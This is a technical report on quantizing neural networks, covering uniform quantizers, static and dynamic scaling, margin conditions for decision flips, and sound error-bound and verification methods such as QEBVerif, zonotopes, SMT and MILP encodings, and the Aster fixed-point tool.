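# Sound and unsound adaptive quantization of neural networks, and sensitivity analysis near decision boundaries

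## What is a quantized network, and what makes one sound?

Quantization reduces the memory and computation needed to run a neural network by representing its numbers with fewer bits. A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a set of sensor readings, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by *weights*, which are constants learned in training. It then adds the products and another constant, the *bias*, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The numbers that pass from one layer to the next are called *activations*. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, called a *logit*, and the class with the largest logit is the network's decision.

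Trained networks usually use 16-bit or 32-bit floating point. Moving from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory they need by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16 (Nagel, Amjad et al., 2021, *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*). Low-bit integer arithmetic also uses less power, which matters a lot in phones, drones and cars. Tesla's self-driving chip, for example, stores all of a network's data and weights as 8-bit integers (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022, *QEBVerif*).

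The drawback is that the quantized network doesn't compute exactly the same function as the high-precision network it approximates, the *reference network*. The two networks put most inputs in the same class, and an input that they put in different classes is a *flip*. Most research on quantization is about keeping accuracy high. A smaller body of work is about proving how large the error can get and where flips can happen.

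### The quantizer and its two errors

The most common kind of quantizer is *uniform*, meaning that the values it can represent are evenly spaced. Its scale s is the step between neighbouring values. Its bit-width b sets how many values there are: 2ᵇ, so 256 for 8 bits and only 16 for 4. Its zero-point z is the integer that stands for the real number zero. To quantize a real number x, the network divides it by the scale, rounds to the nearest integer, adds the zero-point and clamps the result to the available range:

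q = clamp(round(x / s) + z, 0, 2ᵇ − 1)

Clamping turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 2ᵇ − 1 into 2ᵇ − 1. The real number that q stands for is

x̂ = s · (q − z)

Because z is an integer, quantization represents real zero exactly. This is convenient because ReLU and the padding around image edges both produce many zeros. Many systems simplify further by setting z = 0.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, give an example with s = 0.1, z = 10 and b = 8. The representable values then run from −1.0 to 24.5 in steps of 0.1. The number 3.7 becomes 37 + 10 = 47, which converts back to exactly 3.7. The number 3.75 gives 37.5, which rounds to 38, so q is 48, which converts back to 3.8. This error of 0.05 is the largest that rounding can cause inside the range, because every number there is within half a step,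 s/2, of a representable value.

The number 30 lies outside the range. Dividing and adding give 310, which the clamp reduces to 255, and this converts back to 24.5. The resulting *clipping error* of 5.5 is 110 times the largest possible rounding error. Clipping itself sets no limit on the error, since an activation of 100 would also come back as 24.5.

An engineer can remove clipping by raising the scale until the range covers every value, but the rounding error grows with the scale. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Low-bit Model Quantization for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual compromises. A range from the smallest observed value to the largest clips none of them, but a single extreme activation enlarges the step for all the others. A range cut at the 1st and 99th percentiles, for example, keeps the step small but clips the values outside it. The choice is harder with fewer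 bits, because the levels are further apart. Sixteen levels spread over the same span of 25.5 would be 1.7 apart, so rounding could change a value within the range by up to 0.85 instead of 0.05.

The half-step limit on rounding error applies to each number separately, not to the logits. The error in each weight is constant, so an engineer can compute it before deployment. The errors in the activations change with every input and pass from each layer to the next, whose weights may enlarge them or let them cancel.

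### Scales, layers and bit-widths

Three separate choices about precision often get mixed up, partly because authors use the word "dynamic" for more than one of them.

The first concerns the scales of the activations. In *static quantization*, engineers run the network on sample inputs, called calibration data, record the range of each activation, and store the resulting scales in the network as constants. In *dynamic quantization*, the network computes the scales from each input as it runs. *Quantize ONNX Models*, part of the documentation for ONNX Runtime, a software engine that runs trained networks, describes dynamic quantization as usually more accurate but always somewhat slower, because computing scales takes time. NVIDIA's *Quantization Workflows* gives a typical rule, in which the scale is the largest absolute value in a block of activations divided by the largest number the low-bit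 format can hold.

If the activations range from −1 to 30, as they might in the earlier example, a dynamic 8-bit quantizer sets its step to 31/255, or about 0.12. Nothing clips, and no error exceeds about 0.06. If the next input produces activations between −1 and 3, the step shrinks to about 0.016. The weights are the same for every input, so their scales stay fixed.

Engineers must also decide whether every layer gets the same bit-width. In *mixed precision*, some layers or operations use more bits than others, for example 8 bits where errors matter most and 4 elsewhere. Engineers can choose this pattern before deployment and keep it fixed afterward.

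*Adaptive precision* lets the bit-width change from input to input, so the network might use 4 bits for an easy image and 8 for a hard one. A controller, often a small trained network, chooses the bit-width at run time.

Bit-widths and scales can be chosen independently. A network can use 8 bits in every layer with dynamic scales, or a fixed mixture of 4 and 8 bits with static scales. Frank and Ardis (2025), in *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization*, count per-input bit-widths as a form of dynamic quantization, whereas ONNX Runtime and NVIDIA use the term only for dynamic scales. This report uses the narrower sense.

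### What a proof has to name

The term "sound" comes from verification, which uses programs to try to prove properties of other programs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A verifier may answer "true", "false" or "unknown". It is *sound* if every property it declares true is true, and *complete* if it declares every true property true. A verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless, while one that always answered "true" would be complete but dangerous, because it would also declare false properties true.

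Strictly speaking, soundness is a property of a method and its claims. People call a quantized network sound as shorthand when a sound method has proved something about it. For quantization, the usual claim is an *error bound*, a number that the difference between the quantized and reference outputs never exceeds. The claim is well defined only if it specifies a reference network, a region of inputs and a model of arithmetic.

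Zhang and colleagues define the error bound for inputs within a distance r of a given point and illustrate it on a network small enough to check by hand. The quantizer turns the input's two coordinates into the integers 9 and 6, and each may vary by 1 in either direction, which gives nine possible inputs. Across these inputs, the 4-bit network differs from its reference by at most 0.067, so bounds of 0.07 and 0.10 both hold. A sound but incomplete method might prove the 0.10 bound and return "unknown" for 0.07, while a complete method must prove both. If only the weights are quantized and the activations stay in floating point, the largest difference falls to 0.044, so a bound for one version of a network does not carry over to another.

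Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, note that exact methods, which are both sound and complete, struggle to scale to larger networks. Their own method gives up completeness for speed. They also distinguish bounding quantization error from the better-known problem of robustness verification, which is to check whether one network keeps its decision when its input changes slightly. A quantization error bound compares two networks on the same input, so it guarantees only that the quantized network is faithful to the reference network, including where the reference network is wrong.

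The model of arithmetic is the easiest of the three to forget. A proof may treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but a chip rounds at every step, and in floating point even the order of additions can change a sum. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the real-valued network and still fail to bound the outputs of the same network on actual hardware. They note that rounding errors have a known bound in *fixed-point arithmetic*, which works on integers with an implied binary point and so has a constant rounding step.

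A good test score does not show that a quantized network is sound. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, Kiselev (2026) reduced the weights of an image classifier to 6 bits and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy fell by only 0.29 percentage points, which most engineers would readily accept, but 5.3% of the decisions changed. Most of these changes don't show up in the accuracy figure because answers that became right offset answers that became wrong, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't affect accuracy. Even if no decisions had changed on the test set, they could still change on inputs outside it.

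### Static is not the same as sound

A quantized network can be sound or unsound whether its scales are constants or are adjusted at run time.

Ordinary calibrated quantization is static and comes with no proof. It sets its scales from the range of activations in the calibration data, and a later input can produce activations that exceed that range by any amount and are clipped. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen raise a similar objection to quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding during training so that the network can adjust to it. Engineers judge the result on a test set, and no formal guarantee covers other inputs. *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026) gives a probabilistic bound on the output error, but the guarantee may not hold when the bound's terms are estimated from calibration data.

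Fixed scales do give a fixed function to analyse, and some methods use that. For example, the tool Aster, presented in *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023), picks fixed-point precisions that provably keep the roundoff error within a stated bound.

Dynamic scales have one advantage for a proof. A scale fitted to the current values covers all of them, so nothing clips and every error is at most half a step. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) builds on this property. Its system compresses the stored keys and values that a language model rereads for each new word, computes an error bound as it runs, and goes back to the 16-bit originals when the bound is too large. This gives a proof about a network whose precision changes at run time, although the guarantee covers each attention computation separately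 and does not extend to the model's final output.

The table gives one example of each combination.

| | No proof | Proof of a stated property |
|---|---|---|
| **Settled before deployment** | 8-bit quantization with calibrated scales, as ONNX Runtime offers it | Aster, from Lohar and colleagues |
| **Chosen at run time** | Learned bit-width controllers, which Frank and Ardis could train to cut accuracy by 10–65% | CoMPAQt, from Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, which moves to higher precision when a decision is in doubt |

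Few systems belong in the lower right cell. In *Pricing the Risk of Runtime Compression*, Wei and Liu (2026) surveyed systems that serve large language models and found that most of those that change precision at run time offer no guarantee. The exceptions they list all deal with stored keys and values, which Calver's system also compresses.

### When an error cannot change the decision

An error bound on the logits guarantees that the decision stays the same only if the *margin*, the largest logit minus the second largest, is large enough. If no logit moves by more than η and the margin exceeds 2η, the decision cannot change.

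The proof takes one line. Let yₐ be the reference logit of the winning class and yᵣ that of any rival, and put hats on the quantized versions. In the worst case the winner drops by η while the rival climbs by η, so

ŷₐ − ŷᵣ ≥ (yₐ − η) − (yᵣ + η) = (yₐ − yᵣ) − 2η ≥ margin − 2η > 0

and the winner stays ahead of every rival.

If the logits are 2.10, 1.95 and 0.30, the margin is 0.15. With η = 0.05, the condition holds because 2η is 0.10. The first logit can fall only to 2.05, while the second can rise only to 2.00 and the third to 0.35. With η = 0.10, the condition fails because 2η is 0.20. The decision would flip if the first logit fell to 2.00 and the second rose to 2.05, but it would stay the same if the errors raised the first to 2.20 and lowered the second to 1.85, or moved both by the same amount.

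So the condition is sufficient but not necessary. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) derives the same rule for class probabilities instead of logits, and there too an input that fails the test may keep its label. Either version works as long as the margin and the error are in the same units.

The argument also holds with the two networks swapped, because the distance between a quantized logit and its reference is symmetric. If the *quantized* network's margin exceeds 2η, the reference network must make the same decision. This form is more practical, since a device with the resources to run the reference network on every input would have no reason to quantize.

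### Why some inputs flip

The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the largest logit. The margin is zero on the boundary and grows only gradually as inputs move away from it. So for any positive η, inputs close enough to the boundary have a margin below 2η and fail the condition.

Another small example, from Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, uses a network with two inputs, two classes and 4-bit quantization with a step of 1/15. On the input (0.8, 0), the reference logits are 0.09 and 0.01 and the quantized logits are about 0.13 and 0.01, so both networks output the first class. This input fails the margin test, because the first logit moved by about 0.043 and twice that is more than the margin of 0.08. The class stayed the same because the error happened to increase the logit that was already larger. On the input (0.7, 0), the reference logits are 0 and 0.01, so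 the reference network outputs the second class. The quantized logits are about 0.07 and 0.01, so the quantized network outputs the first.

With the second input held at zero, the reference network switches classes when the first input reaches about 0.711. The quantized network switches at 0.700, where its rounded input steps up from 10 to 11. The two networks classify every input between these values differently. An input of exactly 0.7 equals 10.5 steps, a tie that the example rounds up to 11. NVIDIA's software mostly rounds ties to the nearest even number, which here is 10. The networks would then agree at 0.7 but still disagree on inputs slightly above it. A proof about this network would have to state which rounding rule it assumes.

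Almost any quantized classifier similarly changes the class of some inputs near the reference boundary. At a point on that boundary, two logits are equal. Unless quantization introduces exactly the same error in both, the quantized network favours one class there, and normally at all nearby inputs too. Some of those inputs lie on the other side of the reference boundary, so their class changes. The exceptions occur when the possible inputs are discrete, such as 8-bit pixels, and the boundary moves without passing any of them.

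No method can soundly guarantee that a fixed quantizer never flips a decision anywhere in a continuous region that the decision boundary crosses, because in general this is false. A useful guarantee must be weaker. It can give an error bound η for a stated region, which the margin test then uses to certify individual decisions, or it can prove that every flip lies within a band of inputs where the quantized network's margin is below some threshold. CoMPAQt provides the second kind.

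The threshold then determines whether the claim is sound and how many inputs it leaves in doubt. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen drew the band for a toy classifier with two classes. With the threshold at zero there was no band, so every decision counted as safe, and the claim was unsound because flips existed. The smallest thresholds that caught every flip were 10.3 for one class and 7.3 for the other. When they raised these to 45 and 15, the claim remained sound, but nearly half of all possible inputs were in doubt, most of them unnecessarily.

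## How tightly can quantization error be bounded?

Bounding the error in the logits requires tracking rounding errors through every layer. The simplest bounds take milliseconds to compute but become too loose to be useful as networks get deeper. Exact answers can be computed only for small networks. Most research is on methods that give tighter bounds than the simplest ones and scale to larger networks than exact methods can.

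### From one layer to the next

Consider a layer of the reference network that computes ReLU(Wx + b) from an input x. The quantized network has slightly different weights W̃ and biases b̃. It also receives a slightly different input x̃, because earlier layers have already introduced some error. Before the activation function, the two layers differ by

(W̃x̃ + b̃) − (Wx + b) = W̃(x̃ − x) + (W̃ − W)x + (b̃ − b)

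ReLU can't make this difference larger. It leaves two positive numbers unchanged, turns two negative numbers into zeros, and moves a negative number closer to a positive one. The quantized layer then rounds its output, which adds at most half a step. So if nothing clips,

new error ≤ |W̃| · old error + |W̃ − W| · |x| + |b̃ − b| + s/2

where the bars mean the absolute value of each entry. The size of x depends on the input, so the analysis also needs a range for every activation.

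For example, suppose a neuron has weights 0.9 and 0.4, no bias, and two inputs between 0 and 1, and the step is 1/15 throughout. The weight 0.4 is exactly 6 steps, so it doesn't change. The weight 0.9 is 13.5 steps, which rounds to 14, or 0.933. Each input can be off by half a step, or 0.033. The three sources of error are then

- the input errors: (0.933 + 0.4) × 0.033 = 0.044
- the weight change: 0.033 × 1 = 0.033
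- rounding the output: 0.033

and the bound is their sum, about 0.11. The output can reach 20 steps, so it needs at least 5 bits to avoid clipping.

For a single neuron, this bound is nearly as tight as possible. For example, the inputs 0.967 and 0.234 round to 1 and 0.267, which gives a weighted sum of 1.04. This sum is 15.6 steps, which rounds up to 16 steps, or 1.067. The reference neuron outputs 0.964, so the error is 0.103.

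### Why the bound grows with depth

The bound becomes loose when the formula is applied over many layers. If each neuron in a layer has 50 inputs with weights of about 0.1 in absolute value, the absolute weights add up to 5. The bound then multiplies the previous layer's error by 5 in each such layer, or by 3,125 over five layers. In a real network some weights are positive and some negative, so many of the errors cancel. The formula uses absolute values, which treats every error as pushing in the worst direction, even where this is impossible.

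Keeping the signs and using an interval for each error tightens the bound, but not enough. Suppose two neurons both copy the same activation, which has an error of up to 0.03, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The two errors are identical, so they cancel. Interval analysis gives each copy an error between −0.03 and 0.03 but doesn't record that both errors have the same source, so subtracting the intervals gives −0.06 to 0.06.

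Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show this effect. Their tool, QEBVerif, includes an interval version of this calculation, which they tested on classifiers for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 8-bit quantization and 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The interval for the winning logit's error was on average 0.89 wide with one hidden layer, 5.99 with two and 40.84 with three, so each extra layer made it almost seven times wider. A more careful analysis, which tracks how each error depends on the inputs, gave average widths of 1.02, 2.14 and 3.48.

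### Bounding the difference instead of the outputs

Existing verification tools can bound the outputs of the two networks separately, but subtracting those bounds usually gives a loose bound on the quantization error. If a reference logit lies between 2 and 5 and the quantized one between 2.1 and 5.1, subtracting the intervals gives an error anywhere from −2.9 to 3.1, even though the two logits might never differ by more than 0.1 on the same input.

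Cooke, Mo and Xiang (2023), in *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression*, merge the original and quantized networks into a single network that runs both on the same input and subtracts one output from the other in its final layer. Any tool that can bound the output of an ordinary network can then bound the quantization error. They tested this on a network with random weights and three hidden layers of 50 neurons, truncating each weight and bias to four decimal places, which changed each by less than 0.0001. The guaranteed error bound for inputs between 0 and 1 was 0.5008, which is small compared with the range of the network's outputs but thousands of times larger than the change in any single weight. The method covers quantized weights and biases but not quantized activations.

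QEBVerif handles both. Its first stage, *differential reachability analysis*, tracks the difference between the two networks from layer to layer:

1. Compute a range for every neuron in each network.
2. Compute the difference between the inputs that the two networks receive.
3. For each neuron, multiply the incoming differences by the quantized weights, then add the effects of the weight and bias changes and half a step of rounding in each direction.
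4. Work out how the activation functions change this difference. A reference neuron may be always on, always off, or either, and a quantized neuron has six possible patterns because its value can also clip at the top. That makes 18 combinations.
5. Repeat until the output layer. If the final interval lies between −ε and ε, the error bound ε is proved.

Zhang and colleagues work through these steps on the tiny network from the previous section, now letting its two integer inputs vary by up to 3 in either direction, the first from 6 to 12 and the second from 3 to 9. Quantization changes one hidden neuron's weights from 1.2 and −0.2 to 1.25 and −0.25. The hidden layer's step is 0.25, so rounding alone contributes up to 0.125 in either direction. The difference at this neuron lies between −0.194 and 0.133, and at the other hidden neuron between −0.2 and 0.123. After the output layer, the error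 interval is −0.245 to 0.118.

This region has only 49 possible inputs, and checking them all shows that the true errors run from −0.152 to 0.002. The largest error in magnitude occurs at the input (6, 8), where the quantized network rounds a small hidden activation down to zero. The bound of 0.245 is therefore sound but about 60% too high, even for a network with two hidden neurons.

The symbolic version of the analysis reduces this slack. It bounds each neuron above and below with linear expressions in the preceding neurons, rather than with a plain interval. It substitutes these expressions backward until only the network's inputs remain, then subtracts one network's expressions from the other's before evaluating the result numerically, so errors from the same source can cancel.

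If neither version proves the bound, QEBVerif uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimisation under linear constraints with some variables restricted to integers. It writes both networks as constraints and uses a solver to search for an input in the region where the error is at least ε. The bound is false if the solver finds such an input and true if it proves that none exists. The whole method is therefore complete as well as sound, provided the solver has enough time.

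With an hour per task, the symbolic analysis alone settled 60% of tasks in tests on MNIST classifiers and ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Adding MILP raised this to 86%. Giving the solver the difference intervals from the first stage as extra constraints raised it to 89%, although these constraints slowed down some tasks.

For classifiers, QEBVerif bounds the error only in the logit of the reference network's predicted class, but the margin condition also needs bounds on the other logits. Its symbolic analysis can also give loose bounds at very low precision. On a 4-bit ACAS Xu network and the smallest input region, it gave an average interval width of 145.7, while subtracting the two output ranges gave 0.70. The half-step rounding terms are large at 4 bits and build up from layer to layer. Subtracting the ranges avoids this because a 4-bit activation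 cannot leave its small range of representable values.

### Zonotopes

Debbas and colleagues use *zonotopes*, a different way of tracking errors that have a common source. A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of *noise symbols*, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Neurons that depend on the same uncertain quantity share its symbol. In the earlier example, both copies of the activation would have the error 0.03ε, so subtracting one from the other would leave exactly zero.

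Weighted sums map zonotopes exactly to other zonotopes. ReLU, rounding and clamping generally don't, because their graphs have bends or steps. The standard solution is to enclose the function between two parallel lines and add a new noise symbol to cover the gap between them.

A quantized neuron rounds its value and then clamps it. Earlier methods could treat these as separate operations, each with its own pair of lines and its own new symbol. Debbas and colleagues instead enclose the combined function, a staircase with a flat stretch at each end. They divide the problem into six cases according to where the neuron's range falls on the staircase, and prove that their lines are as close together as possible in each case.

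Suppose a neuron's value before rounding lies between −4 and 6.2 steps, below the upper clamp. The output is zero for negative values and then rises in steps to 6. The paper's formulas enclose this output within about 1.42 of the line y = 0.63x + 1.11, using one new symbol. Bounding the rounding first and the clamping afterward would give a total uncertainty of about 1.65, spread over two new symbols. A deep network has hundreds of these neurons, so halving the number of new symbols also saves time.

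The lines still allow some impossible outputs, such as negative ones. A *constrained* zonotope excludes these with extra inequalities, for example that the output must be between 0 and 6. However, computing the final error bound then requires solving two linear optimisation problems for every output. If the solver takes more than two seconds, the method uses the plain zonotope's bound, which is looser but still sound.

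Debbas and colleagues compared both versions with QEBVerif's symbolic analysis, without its MILP stage, on ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. They used one central input and let each coordinate vary by a given radius. The table shows the average width of the error interval.

| Radius | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
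| 6/256 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13/256 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19/256 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26/256 | 1108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

At the two smallest radii, the constrained zonotope produced intervals roughly 70–85% narrower than QEBVerif's and took 65–80% less time. From a radius of 13/256 upward, QEBVerif's intervals were narrower. The plain version took about 2 milliseconds on average, nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif, but its intervals were the widest of the three at larger radii.

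The constrained zonotope's advantage at small radii comes mostly from the 6-bit networks. At a radius of 6/256, its average width was 5.1 for 6 bits, and QEBVerif's was 34.3. At 8 bits the widths were 5.1 and 7.6, and at 10 bits they were 3.7 and 2.8, so QEBVerif did slightly better there. This fits the earlier finding that QEBVerif's symbolic analysis performs poorly at low precision.

At larger radii, the zonotope bounds give little information about quantization. At a radius of 19/256, they varied by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although the rounding step is 16 times smaller at 10 bits. This is probably because the method analyses the two networks separately and then subtracts the results, so it would report a large possible difference even between a network and an identical copy. Sharing the input noise symbols between the two networks barely changed the average width of the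 bounds, so most of the excess width probably comes from the symbols that each network adds separately at its hidden neurons.

Even the best of these intervals may be too wide in practice. An error interval 1.4 wide can't prove any error bound below 0.7, and the bounds that Zhang and colleagues tried to prove on ACAS Xu ranged from 0.05 to 0.4.

Another approach uses *semidefinite programming*, a kind of optimisation over matrices. Li, Drummond and Duncan (2020), in *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks*, describe the inputs, activation functions and rounding with quadratic inequalities, and search for the smallest error bound consistent with all of them. This method can handle activation functions other than ReLU, but its running time grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons, so doubling that number makes the calculation take about 64 times as long. The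 analysis also assumes no clipping.

### Exact verification

Exact methods describe every operation on the chip, including rounding, rather than enclosing the network in a simpler shape. They then search for an input that violates the property. Most of this work is about the robustness of a single quantized network, but the same techniques can compare two networks, as QEBVerif's MILP stage does.

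*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) introduced the first complete method for networks with more than one bit per value. The method uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether any values can make a logical formula true. Some SMT solvers can reason directly about the bits in a computer's integers. The formula encodes the network and the condition that its output violates the property. If no values satisfy the formula, the property holds.

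How the sums in the formula are written strongly affects how long the solver takes. A neuron with hundreds of inputs adds hundreds of products, and a chip usually adds them one after another. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split each sum in half, then split the halves, and so on. The result is identical because they allow enough bits to avoid overflow. When the products were added one after another, their solver finished only the 6-bit network, with a median time of 3 hours 25 minutes per check. Splitting the sums cut that to 18 minutes and allowed the solver to handle higher precision, though the time roughly doubled with each extra bit, reaching almost 9 hours at 10 bits. Three other leading solvers failed even at 6 bits.

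Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, combined several changes to make verification up to a thousand times faster than with existing tools. They compute a range for each neuron, then use these ranges to fix values that can't vary and to store the others in as few bits as possible. They also remove redundant calculations from the formula.

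Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022) replaced SMT with MILP in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. MILP solvers have no built-in operation for rounding or shifting bits, but constraining an integer k to satisfy k ≤ v < k + 1 makes it equal to v rounded down. Their tool was about ten times faster than the SMT methods in most cases where both finished, and it solved more problems.

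An exact method can also count violations. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues compared two small networks that detect Parkinson's disease from voice measurements. They varied two of the 22 measurements for one patient with the disease, which gave a region of 1,089 possible inputs. One network misclassified 12 of these inputs and the other 273, but an ordinary verifier would report both as "not robust". Across 11 such regions, however, the network with 273 errors was more robust on average, so a count for one region isn't enough to choose between them.

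### How hard is the exact problem?

Henzinger and colleagues proved a theorem that researchers often cite for the claim that quantization makes verification fundamentally harder. The theorem applies under conditions that real networks don't meet.

Verifying ordinary ReLU networks is *NP-complete* in exact arithmetic when the properties are written as linear inequalities. Roughly, this means a computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks can be *PSPACE-hard*, which means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a huge amount of time. This class, PSPACE, contains every problem in NP, and most researchers believe it also contains harder ones.

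Their theorem allows the property to be a formula about individual output bits. It also allows bit-widths to be written in binary, so a short description can define an enormous neuron. The proof uses this to fit an entire truth table into one neuron. For a logical formula with 30 "for all" variables, the neuron would need more than a billion bits.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, showed that when the precision is fixed, verifying either linear properties or properties about individual bits is NP-complete, just as verification is for ordinary networks. The problem is in NP because a counterexample is a single input with a limited number of bits, and running the network on it is quick. They also point out that the 2020 theorem gives only a lower bound on the difficulty, although people sometimes read it as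 proving the problem PSPACE-complete.

Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the quantized network, because formulas about bits are only NP-complete on their own. Alsmann and colleagues instead attribute it to those formulas, which can express more than linear inequalities can. But their own result suggests that the formulas alone aren't enough and that the enormous bit-widths are essential, because the problem stays in NP when precision is fixed.

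At 4 or 8 bits, quantization doesn't move verification into a harder complexity class, but it can make the search slower in practice. The best solvers for ordinary networks rely on each ReLU having only two linear pieces. An 8-bit activation can have up to 256 flat pieces, one for each value it can take.

### The largest networks so far

The table gives the largest networks on which each approach has produced results. The figure for Li and colleagues comes from Zhang and colleagues.

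| Approach | What it proves | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite programming (Li and colleagues) | Error bound without clipping | 4 hidden layers of 10 neurons |
| Merged network (Cooke and colleagues) | Error bound for quantized weights and biases | 3 hidden layers of 50 |
| Zonotopes (Debbas and colleagues) | Error bound | 6 hidden layers of 50 |
| Differential analysis (Zhang and colleagues) | Error bound for the winning logit | 4 hidden layers of 1,024 |
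| Differential analysis with MILP (Zhang and colleagues) | Whether a given error bound is true | 2 hidden layers of 512 |
| SMT (Giacobbe and colleagues) | Whether a decision is robust | 890 neurons at 6–10 bits; 2,238 at 6 bits |

The network with four layers of 1,024 neurons has about 4 million weights and biases, far fewer than the billions in a modern language model. Even at this size, the bounds were often too loose. Each task was to prove an error bound between 1 and 8 when each pixel could change by at most 3 of its 255 brightness levels. With 8-bit quantization, the symbolic analysis proved 27 of the 150 tasks and took about four and a half minutes per task. Plain zonotopes are fast enough that they might handle larger networks, but Debbas and colleagues tested them only on ACAS Xu.

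### More bits do not always mean more robust decisions

Adding a bit halves the rounding step, so error bounds usually shrink as precision rises. But Giacobbe and colleagues showed that robustness does not always rise with precision, so a robustness proof for a 6-bit network does not necessarily cover the 8-bit version.

Their example is a network with one input and two outputs. The first output is a constant that rounds to 4 with one fractional bit, 2 with two bits and 3 with three bits. The second output equals the input. If the input is 1.5 and an attacker can change it by up to 1, the second output can reach 2.5. This exceeds the first output only in the two-bit version, so the decision is robust with one bit, not robust with two, and robust again with three.

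This can happen because extra bits limit how large an error can be but don't determine its direction. For example, 5/16 rounds up to 0.5 with one fractional bit, down to 0.25 with two and up to 0.375 with three. An error can reduce the winning class's lead or increase it, depending on its direction.

The same thing happened in a real classifier. Giacobbe and colleagues checked 244 handwritten digits at every precision from 6 to 10 bits, and found that some were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable to attack at 9 and 10. More bits still helped on average. The share of digits that the network classified correctly and robustly rose from 69.7% at 6 bits to 91.4% at 9 and 10.

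For the same reason, verifying the reference network doesn't verify the quantized one. In 25% of the 6-bit tests, only the reference network was robust, and in another 3.3%, only the quantized network was. At 10 bits, each kind of mismatch fell to 0.4%.

An error bound can close this gap. If the reference network passes the margin test throughout a region, every quantized version with a proven error bound no larger than the one used in the test must agree with it there. Where the margin is too small to pass the test, a robustness proof holds only for the bit-widths the engineer checked, including any chosen by an optimisation program.

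## How can a fixed precision be chosen with a proof?

The methods so far check a network that is already quantized. But an engineer designing a device often starts with the error the system can tolerate, perhaps from a safety proof, and needs to find the fewest bits that provably keep the error within that limit. Trying every combination of precisions is impractical, because ten operations with 28 possible precisions each have about 300 trillion combinations.

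Lohar and colleagues built Aster, which treats this as an optimisation problem. The engineer supplies a trained network, a range for each input and the largest permitted output error. Aster returns a fixed-point format for every variable and constant, along with code that a compiler can turn into a circuit. Each format has integer bits, which determine how large a number can get, and π fractional bits, which make the step between adjacent values 2^−π. Aster assumes that the chip drops surplus bits instead of rounding to the nearest value, so each rounding can introduce an error of up to a whole step instead of half a step.

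The error is measured against the same network computed in exact real arithmetic. The resulting bound holds over the controller's whole operating range, whereas most bounds in the previous section hold only near a chosen input.

### How Aster chooses the bits

Lohar and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. One input lies between −10 and 10, the other lies between −5 and 5, and the permitted error is 0.1.

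Aster first runs an interval analysis to find how large each value can get. In the hidden layer, the weighted sums stay between −3 and 3 before the biases are added and between −5 and 5 after. Aster assigns 3 integer bits to the sums before the biases and 4 to the sums after, because 3 bits, including the sign, cover −4 to 4 and 4 bits cover −8 to 8.

It then chooses the fractional bits. Each layer has two unknowns, one for its weighted sums and one for the results after adding the bias. Call them a and b in the hidden layer, and c and d in the output layer. If the inputs are exact, the error constraint is

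0.3 · (2^−a + 2^−b) + 2^−c + 2^−d ≤ 0.1

The factor 0.3 is the sum of the output neuron's two weights, 0.1 and 0.2, which scale any error from the hidden layer. (The paper's worked example has 0.35, the figure for the hidden layer's weights. This is larger, so it is still safe here.)

The quantity to minimise is an estimate of the total number of bits. Extra bits in the weighted sums add the most to this estimate, because those sums involve many multiplications. Suppose each unknown can be anything from 4 to 8. If all four must be equal, the smallest value that works is 5, which gives an estimate of 260. The mixture with the lowest estimate is a = 4, b = 5, c = 4 and d = 7, which gives 216 and has an error bound of 0.098. It saves bits in the multiplications and uses some of them in the additions.

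Because 2^−a is not linear in a, Aster lists its possible values and gives each one a variable that must be 0 or 1, with exactly one of them equal to 1. This encoding is exact. Aster's approximations are in the interval analysis, which overestimates the ranges, and in the error constraint, which assumes that every error takes its worst value and grows by the largest factor in the layer.

Another constraint rules out overflow. A sum that stays below 3 in exact arithmetic could be slightly larger after rounding, so the range plus the accumulated error must stay below 4.

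The solver treats each weighted sum as a single operation that rounds once, at the end. Aster then calculates how precisely the chip must compute the sum to make this true. Adding p products takes ⌈log₂ p⌉ + 1 extra fractional bits, which is 3 for four inputs and 10 for 500. The running total may overflow, but binary integers wrap around, so the final result is still correct as long as it fits its format.

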